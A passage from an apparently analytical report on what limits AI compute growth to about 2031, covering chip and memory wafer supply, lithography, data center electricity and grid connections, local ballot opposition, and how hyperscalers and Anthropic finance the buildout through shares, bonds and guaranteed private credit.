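AI companies can take more chipmaking capacity from phones and computers. Smartphone makers were due to use about 437,000 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts, and all of them would supply about 8.

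AI systems could still take more memory from other products, since server modules and HBM use 51% of the DRAM supply in 2026, measured in bits. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, this would free bits of ordinary DRAM equal to almost 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would supply only about a quarter of HBM demand.

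Rising prices are already causing some of this shift. The DRAM in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and now costs about $150, an increase that is harder for makers of cheap phones to absorb. Patel expects worldwide phone sales to drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, while his colleagues' main forecast is a much smaller fall of 10–15% in consumer devices.

Even if servers took all the DRAM produced, their supply would only double. If memory per unit of compute stayed the same, that would support nine months of growth in compute at the current rate. Taking capacity from consumers would not raise the 200-gigawatt limit set by lithography, because that figure is already based on AI using every lithography machine.

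Using older factories would raise the ceiling, since they can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's B100 does only about three times as many operations per second as the 7-nanometer A100 at the same numerical precision. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also apply to new 7-nanometer chips. Patel suggested that 7-nanometer factories might provide another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

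Dylan Patel replied that operations per second understate the difference between chips. A large model runs on many chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. Less powerful chips require the model to be spread over more of them, so they spend more time waiting for data. When two large Chinese models generate 100 tokens a second, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the earlier Hopper chips by about 20 times, although they perform only two or three times as many operations per second.

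But this example partly supports the host. Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain came from better design and networking, some of which would also work on 7-nanometer chips. Patel accepts that companies might turn to older factories if they get desperate enough for compute. Memory is the bigger problem, because the 3-nanometer wafers account for only 55% of the EUV exposures behind a gigawatt, and most of the rest are for DRAM. Using older factories for logic chips would therefore let the same EUV machines support at most a little over twice as many gigawatts, and each gigawatt would provide less compute.

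Better chip designs look more promising because they get more performance from each wafer. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. The gain is larger for AI agents, which depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. These improvements help run existing models, but they may do less for giant training runs.

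Designers could also try to use less HBM and more ordinary DRAM, which provides three or four times as many bits per wafer but delivers data much more slowly. An HBM4 stack takes up 11–13 millimeters along the edge of a chip and moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM in the same space moves 64–128 gigabytes a second, or 20–40 times less. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. That might be acceptable for jobs that can run overnight, but Patel thinks the customers who pay the most want fast answers.

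A longer-term solution is 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells so that each EUV exposure produces many more bits. Patel thinks it will very likely arrive, but not before the end of the decade, and manufacturers would have to refit their factories to make it.

Even if AI used every EUV machine, new compute could still grow. In 2030, 100 new machines would add about 14% to the existing 700. Faster machines might add another 10% a year, and better designs might get 40% more compute from each wafer every year, though both figures are guesses. Together, these gains would make new compute grow by about 75% a year, half the current rate of 150%.

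## Electricity, sites and local consent

By 2030, lithography machines may allow chipmakers to produce 200 gigawatts' worth of AI chips a year. Running one year's output would take about a fifth of the US grid's generating capacity of roughly 1,000 gigawatts. Patel says more than 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) puts North America's share of the power for the giant data centers proposed in 2025 at 80%. Most of the argument about electricity is therefore about US grids and towns.

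### What a site needs

An AI site needs a huge, steady supply of electricity from the grid, its own generators or both. Transformers lower the high voltage of long-distance power lines to a level the equipment can use, and cooling systems carry away the heat. The developer also needs permits, for example to build on the land and to run generators that pollute the air.

Researchers usually compare sites by IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, an Amazon site for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. In September, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 946 megawatts. Each can draw more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Cooling typically adds 20% at a hyperscaler's site and 40% elsewhere, so New Carlisle probably needs more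 than 1,200 megawatts at its peak.

Colossus 2, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI), is a good example of getting power quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the site's construction from satellite images and company filings. Land clearing began at the end of February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts by October and 946 by mid-June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. The company had reportedly hoped to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, and came close in nearly 16. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

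It also installed a large bank of batteries. The servers in an AI data center repeatedly change their power draw by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Batteries absorb these swings, which would otherwise disturb the generators or the grid.

### Forecasts to 2030

The IEA, an intergovernmental body, expects the world's data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. A one-gigawatt power plant takes about six weeks to produce one terawatt-hour. The agency's November 2026 outlook puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

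Forecasts from people closer to the AI industry are much higher. In 2025, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that this demand could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 if recent growth continues. Drawing 100 gigawatts nonstop would use 876 TWh a year, almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use, including those not used for AI.

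The forecasts differ mainly because Ostrovsky extends a trend, while the IEA allows for bottlenecks. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centers to triple in five years, which is growth of about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At these rates, the compute in use could grow about 75% a year. The world's stock of AI compute has recently grown by 160% a year, so the IEA forecast implies a sharp slowdown.

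The agency correctly predicted total data center consumption in 2025, but its AI forecast looks low. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, and Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 in 2026. Unless the pace drops or many chips sit idle, capacity will triple well before 2030.

### Energy, peaks and connections

People who say that AI is running out of power may mean that the world generates too little electricity, that the grid can't meet peak demand, or that new sites can't connect to the grid in time.

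Data centers' total electricity use is less of a problem than its local effects. World electricity use is forecast to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year through 2030, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA expects data centers to account for only about 8% of that growth. They now use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, but Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) notes that they are concentrated in a few places, where they can strain the local supply.

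Peak demand limits new data centers more tightly than average demand does. A grid might have plants that can generate 100 gigawatts and demand that averages 60 but reaches 95 on a few hot afternoons. New data centers that draw 10 gigawatts would fit easily for most of the year, but on those afternoons they would push demand to 105. Utilities would have to build new plants for a few hours of use, unless the data centers halved their demand at those times.

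America has a lot of generating capacity that sits idle between peaks in demand. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the example of a gas plant in Rock Springs, Maryland, which produces only 2% of what it could over a year. The article also cites Norris and colleagues (2025), who found that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers cut their power use at peak times. They would lose about 0.25% of their computing over a year, equivalent to a complete shutdown for 22 hours. Patel thinks enough batteries and backup plants could free as much as 200 gigawatts, but warns that the regulatory side is "not easy".

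Adding energy at the wrong time doesn't help much. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. Over about the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. A data center that runs all night needs batteries to use that cheap midday power at night.

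Connecting a site to the grid takes the longest. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that requests for more than 200 megawatts were taking over 55 months to process. Transformer deliveries used to take 24 to 30 months and now take four to five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. AEP Ohio, a utility, stopped connecting new data centers because its grid could not handle the load.

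Developers who bypass the grid face a queue for gas turbines, orders for which rose 70% in 2025. Only three manufacturers make the large combined-cycle turbines that get the most electricity from their fuel. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that they could produce 60 gigawatts of turbines a year for all their customers, and AI would get only part of that.

### What electricity costs

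Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI site. A site with a gigawatt of IT power and another 20% for cooling, running at full power all year, uses 10.5 TWh. At an assumed price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about $840 million. Renting that much AI compute costs $10–13 billion a year, according to the Patel interview, so at $12 billion electricity accounts for about 7%. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by about 7%. Patel gets the same result for a single H100, whose running cost would rise from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

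The site could also buy its own generators. Patel's interviewer put the cost of a combined-cycle plant at $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel replied that paying as much as $3,500 for an alternative could still make sense. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas power needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, so that it can keep running when demand varies or a machine fails. At $3,500 per kilowatt, our site would spend $5.5–7.1 billion on generators, or about six months' rent. That is well worth paying if the company's chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse for a year.

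Flexible use looks even better, because losing 0.25% of the year's computing would cost about $30 million, which is trivial compared with a year's delay. Ostrovsky counters that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A US energy advisory board quoted in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* says some AI work can move to a region with spare power. Sites would still need a dependable supply, though, and the people the board consulted generally expected much of it to come from new gas plants.

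### Can money buy power in time?

Patel argues that buyers who gain so much from speed will find other sources of power if the best turbines are sold out. They can buy modified aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These options are often dirtier or less efficient, but Patel's advice is "Just be inefficient." SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, with orders from data centers in the hundreds of gigawatts. Ostrovsky also thinks supply will probably keep up. American power generation was flat for decades because demand was flat, so the record is weak evidence of how fast companies could build when someone is willing to pay.

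Others, including CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, have called electricity the tightest limit on American AI. The IEA also doubts that on-site generation would be faster for the whole industry, because companies are competing for the same turbines. It expects only 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030. Patel expects about half of new capacity to have its own power by the end of the decade, which would be far more. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects the IEA tracks had begun clearing land or building. Construction is better evidence than turbine orders, which buyers can cancel or resell, and for now it supports the IEA's lower forecast.

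In September 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, OpenAI and others, told analysts, "We can ship significantly more," but wondered whether customers would install the chips on time. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that he also mentioned late data center buildings and scarce memory. Broadcom expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years, enough for about 30 gigawatts, and Tan said customers might not have all of them running by then. This is strong evidence that sites are a constraint, since a chipmaker has an incentive to promise more sales. It is weaker evidence about electricity, which was at most one of several reasons for Tan's doubt.

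The biggest sites have still kept growing. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. OpenAI's site in Abilene grew from about 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026 to 0.8 in November. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies are also paying six times as much for memory, which they would be unlikely to do if they lacked the power to run it.

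So far, the evidence favors Patel's side on companies with plenty of money. Getting power has cost them more and delayed some of their sites by months, but it hasn't stopped them from building. Smaller companies that can't pay for their own generators are probably worse off.

It is harder to say whether this will hold at several times the current pace. The largest site Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts that spring. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 gigawatts by then. Labor could also run short. Patel's interviewer noted that Abilene had about 5,000 workers for 1.2 gigawatts, so 100 gigawatts would take around 400,000, and that the US has 800,000 electricians. Patel agreed that labor was a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple. He hopes factories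 in Asia will ship whole rows of servers with the wiring and cooling already installed.

### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place could spread a training run over several. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, while a frontier training run could need 10 by the end of the decade if trends continue. Epoch AI's researchers worked out how a 10-gigawatt run might use 23 sites near existing gas plants, linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber.

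Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's errors. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients so that every copy gets the same update before the next batch of data.

The difficulty is doing this fast enough. The researchers imagined training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which requires 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds per update, and the researchers allowed another quarter of a second for communication. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fiber. At 16 bits per number, sending the full gradient over a link that carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second takes about 190 milliseconds. The total of roughly 0.22 seconds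 is within the limit, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

The network in Epoch AI's design would cost about $410 million, less than 0.3% of the $150 billion needed for the racks of chips. But each link would have to carry 15 times as much data as Microsoft's network for AI data centers can. That network supports up to 400 terabits a second, according to a company executive quoted by Lockwood in *Multicluster training*.

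Developers already split training between sites on a smaller scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a model trained at several locations, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. But extra links cause more failures, and future training methods might need more communication than long-distance cables can handle. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they split training.

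Spreading a training system across several sites avoids the limits of a local grid, but the whole system still needs 10 gigawatts. It also needs permission from 23 communities instead of one.

### Local opposition

That permission is getting harder to obtain. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that they sided against the data centers in nearly every case. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. We can't infer from these results how the rest of the country would vote, because the votes happened where opponents were organized enough to get a measure onto the ballot, but losing almost everywhere is still a bad sign for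 developers.

Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky describes a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that linked growing demand to lower average prices at the state level. A utility can spread the cost of its existing lines and plants over more sales, but if it has to build new ones and the data center doesn't pay for them, other customers' bills go up. Wholesale power prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, although some observers blame bad forecasts by the grid operator.

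The air pollution is easier to measure. xAI hurriedly installed gas turbines for its first Colossus site in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers working for *TIME* found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods. Water use depends on the cooling design. Colossus 2 uses dry cooling, which needs far less water than evaporative cooling but generally more electricity.

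Some places have adopted temporary moratoria on new projects. Lawsuits are challenging these as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. A moratorium in one town may do little to national supply if the developer can build in the next county. But a developer that moves also needs a new grid connection, which could be a serious setback if it has already waited several years for one at the first site. Statewide bans would reduce supply more because they would rule out many prepared sites at once.

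Fast building can create local resistance. A company in a hurry is more likely to run dirty generators and less likely to spend a year talking to residents. The utility also has to guess how much power the site will use, and its other customers may pay if it guesses wrong. Suppose one company saves six months by building this way, and the bad publicity delays ten later projects by three months each. The industry gains six months of operation but loses 30 in total. Most of the delayed projects may belong to competitors, in which case the company that caused the delays has little reason to slow down.

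This is one of the few ways a rush could leave AI with less compute than steady building would. There is little evidence that it has happened yet. New capacity has kept growing, and Patel expects developers to find willing places in Texas, Wyoming and elsewhere, with plenty of money to offer them. But the November votes came too late to affect sites that opened in 2026, so their effect will show up in 2027 and 2028.

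### China and the Gulf

China has much less trouble adding power. It connected 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, so the average output is much lower than the capacity, but China also added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas.

China still has far smaller AI sites than the United States, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts its power use at 170 megawatts, or 18% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Cheap, plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but it can't replace the chips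 China is unable to make or buy.

The Gulf states have energy and money, and their governments don't have to win local ballot measures, but their projects aren't necessarily quick. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers power trend* lists a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia. Its first 300 megawatts will reportedly open in 2028, three years after the developers signed the deal. War is also a risk, since data centers in conflict zones have come under attack, according to the IEA. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could slow construction and disrupt the Gulf's investments in AI.

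## Paying for the buildout

A gigawatt AI site costs about $50 billion, and its owner has to pay most of that before the site earns anything. Until recently, the hyperscalers could cover this with profits from their older businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. In 2026 they used nearly all of those profits, so further rounds of the investment loop increasingly depend on shareholders, bond buyers and specialized lenders.

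### Profits

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. For Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together, Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Their capital expenditure was more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from the same quarter of 2025. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and stocked up on chips to sell.

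The squeeze will probably worsen before it eases. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond investments at Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. The forecast assumes that growth in capital expenditure, and therefore the loop, will slow. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend $1 trillion in 2027. If they raised spending by another 70% in 2028, they would need an extra $700 billion that year.

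Brill takes some comfort from the hyperscalers' earnings. Since the end of 2024, their debts have grown by $365 billion and their yearly earnings by $323 billion. But this measure of earnings (EBITDA) leaves out the biggest cost of owning chips, which is depreciation, the value they lose each year. Renting out chips therefore raises a company's EBITDA even if the rent will never cover what the company paid for them.

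The hyperscalers have also promised to keep buying. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital expenditure at Google's 2026 rate, although they also cover energy and goods that Google will resell. These commitments encourage suppliers to build factories, but they also make it harder for Google to stop buying if demand is lower than expected.

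### Shares

AI developers don't have an advertising business to pay for their chips, so they sell shares. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven of its suppliers and partners bought another $26 billion of shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

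Selling shares is the safest way to fund a risky investment because shareholders can't demand their money back. But even a record sale is small next to the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company owes $69.8 billion within a year of September 30, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It expects to pay another $150–175 billion under contracts that don't fix an amount.

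Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, which almost covers the first year's compute payments but not salaries as well. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, so revenue would have to rise by about 70% to match them. That is a small increase for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, but the payments would be ruinous if growth stopped. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for compute it doesn't use. About a quarter of the total, or $213.8 billion, is in commitments that the company has a right to cancel or that depend on conditions not yet met.

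Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter has little to do with its ability to pay for the buildout. About $21.9 billion of it was an accounting charge, mainly because investors held notes exchangeable for shares that had become more valuable. Its operating loss was only $567 million.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, or about $14 billion, though the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing between September and November, and it has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Investors gave Anthropic a record sum, but they could offer OpenAI much less even though its bill is larger.

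### Bonds

AI companies and their suppliers had raised a record $599 billion of debt in 2026 by late November, up from $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Borrowers with good credit ratings raised most of it. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds (loans split up and sold to many investors), and Google's parent, Alphabet, sold about $80 billion. Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler that sold none.

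The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The bond market has absorbed the borrowing so far, and Brill says companies with good ratings still pay less than 0.8 percentage points more in interest than the US government.

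Weaker companies are finding it harder to borrow. 董 (2026), in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, cites a Bloomberg report that some American data center developers were paying as much as 7.2%, even on bonds with good ratings. Investors sold off bonds from the cloud company CoreWeave in October because they worried about its growing debts. Insurance against a default by Meta or Oracle also became much more expensive.

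Higher interest rates would add little to the cost of AI chips, because chips lose value so fast that interest is a minor part of their cost. Using the earlier assumptions, a dollar of chips has to bring in 40 cents a year, with 30 cents covering lost value and 10 cents going to investors. If investors want 12 cents instead, the total rises by only 5%. By comparison, a dollar spent on a building that loses 4% of its value a year would have to bring in 16 cents instead of 14, an increase of 14%. Credit is more likely to slow AI when lenders refuse to lend at all, as they often do when they can't judge the risk.

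### Private credit

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond sale. They get much of their money from insurers and pension funds, which want steady payments over many years. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that AI companies would have to rely more on debt and that private credit would play a fast-growing role. They thought the risks to the financial system were moderate, as long as AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

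A hyperscaler often uses private credit through a separate company that exists only to own one data center. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, describes the usual arrangement. Several investors put in some money and the new company borrows the rest. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. Meta is doing this with data centers in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It is putting up 20%, about $8 billion, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

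The debt belongs to the separate company, so it doesn't appear among Meta's own debts, although Meta's rent repays it. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes BIS economists who call this "shadow borrowing". According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), Federal Reserve data show over $1 trillion of leases that haven't begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and other commitments. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and commitments total just over $4 trillion. This is the amount they might have to pay over many years, mostly for things they want.

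### Who bought Anthropic's chips?

Suppliers can help a customer borrow by promising to cover some of the lenders' losses. Anthropic used this method for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reconstructs the deal:

1. Lenders led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages promise $34.5 billion to a new company, AI XPV Platform.
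2. The new company uses the money to buy racks of chips. The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more at risk than the equipment already delivered.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps design and supply the chips, can take over the lease or have someone sell the racks. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

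The lenders chose among three classes of debt with different risks:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults while the new company still owes the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sell for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders get all of it. Broadcom pays them the remaining $10 billion they are owed, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $32 billion instead, the A1 and A2 lenders get their $30 billion back, the B lenders get $2 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing.

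The 2.75 percentage point difference between A2 and B is worth $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of that, because A2 lenders also get their money back sooner. But it isn't clear that anyone would have lent Anthropic $24 billion at 8.5% without a guarantee.

Anthropic's data centers have similar financing. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply it to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still asked for 7.75% interest, perhaps because they feared construction delays.

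### What the deal says about lenders

Anthropic's $50 billion building program is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow far more than its annual revenue. When Anthropic announced the program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders put up almost the whole $50 billion, much of it before they could see how fast revenue would grow in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that finance probably won't be the first limit on frontier companies' compute.

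That seems right for the next year or two, but we can't tell from this case how far lenders would go. They took on Anthropic's credit risk without Broadcom's protection for only $4.5 billion, or 13%, of the chip debt. Anthropic was also the fastest-growing company of its size. A developer whose revenue had stalled might not have found lenders, and we rarely hear about failed deals.

Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited debt either. Together with Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone, it hopes to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take around $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, its guarantees would cover about $580 billion, well over the $350 billion of AI chips it expects to ship in two years. Some of the early debt would be repaid by then, but lenders would still start to question whether Broadcom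 could honor its guarantees.

For smaller cloud companies, capital is already the main bottleneck, according to a sponsored article in The Information. The executives it quotes were less pessimistic, though they have an interest in reassuring lenders. Charles Fisher of the cloud company Lambda thought the problem could be more about timing, and Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said the capital markets would always fund contracts with creditworthy customers. If Robbins is right, the bottleneck is finding a customer or guarantor that lenders trust, and that is usually one of a few very large companies.

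### When the leaders run out of room

Frontier companies have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. With xAI and the frontier laboratories within Google and Meta included, the total was probably still less than half. Smaller developers used some of the rest, and social media companies used some to choose which advertisements and posts to show their users.

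OpenAI and Anthropic may run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute sooner than in Epoch AI's illustration. In that scenario, the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so their share rises from 20% to 80% in nearly five years. But the world's compute has lately grown about 2.6-fold a year. If that continued and the companies kept quadrupling theirs, their share would grow by 54% a year and reach 80% in a little over three years.

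After that, the leaders can quadruple their compute each year only if the world's total compute also quadruples. Each year's purchases of compute would have to be four times the previous year's. If a dollar buys 30% more compute every year, spending has to rise 3.1-fold annually. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double. In 2025, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose 70%, and the amount of compute added worldwide was about 2.7 times the previous year's. If compute per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending would have to rise 2.5-fold a year.

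The table starts with $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure in 2027 and gives its share of world output in brackets. It assumes world output is $120 trillion that year and grows by 5% a year in dollars.

| Year | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending doubles every year | Spending grows 3.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion (1.3%) | $2 trillion (1.6%) | $3.1 trillion (2.5%) |
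| 2029 | $2.9 trillion (2.2%) | $4 trillion (3.0%) | $9.6 trillion (7.3%) |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion (3.5%) | $8 trillion (5.8%) | $30 trillion (21%) |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion (5.7%) | $16 trillion (11%) | $92 trillion (63%) |

The starting point may be too low, since TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. If spending doubles every year from that higher start, it would reach the level in each later row about seven months sooner. By 2030 the fastest path comes close to the quarter of world output that GATE's planner would spend immediately, and by 2031 it is impossible unless the world economy is growing much faster by then.

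In the middle column, the $8 trillion of new equipment in 2030 would need to bring in $3.2 trillion of extra income a year if each dollar spent had to bring in 40 cents. AI companies could earn that by doing a little over 4% of the world's paid work if they collected its full value, but they would have to do 43% if they collected a tenth of it. The following year's purchases would require twice as much again. So fourfold growth can't continue for long after the leaders run out of room, unless AI is already automating a large part of the economy by then.

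Progress can continue even when growth in spending slows. Suppose the world's compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year and spending then stays flat, while chips continue to get 30% better value each year. If no chips wear out, the stock grows by 80% in the first year, 58% in the second and 48% in the third. There is then 4.2 times as much compute as at the start, compared with nearly 18 times as much if the 2.6-fold annual growth had continued.

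### Suppliers as investors

A fall in confidence could hit AI companies harder because so many of them have invested in one another. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix had joined an earlier funding round, as Anthropic announced in May. InterCapital reports that Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

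Deals in which chipmakers invest in their own customers can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, even though no outside customer has paid for anything. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

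Circular money is a fairly small part of Anthropic's funding. Suppliers and partners provided about 22% of what the company received from its November share sales, and Amazon's $25 billion is at most a quarter of what Anthropic will spend with Amazon. Most of the rest has to come from outside investors and paying customers. The greater danger is that these suppliers and partners would lose in several ways at once if Anthropic failed. Broadcom, for example, would lose a major customer and the value of its Anthropic shares, and it would also have to honor its guarantee.

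If Anthropic defaulted, its racks would probably have to be sold at a bad time. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, which is also when used chips sell for least. Suppose debt pays for all $34.5 billion of the racks and Anthropic repays a fifth of the original amount each year. After two years it still owes $20.7 billion. If the racks have lost 30% of their value each year, they are worth $16.9 billion, too little to repay the lenders. If they have lost 17% a year, they are worth $23.8 billion, which is enough.

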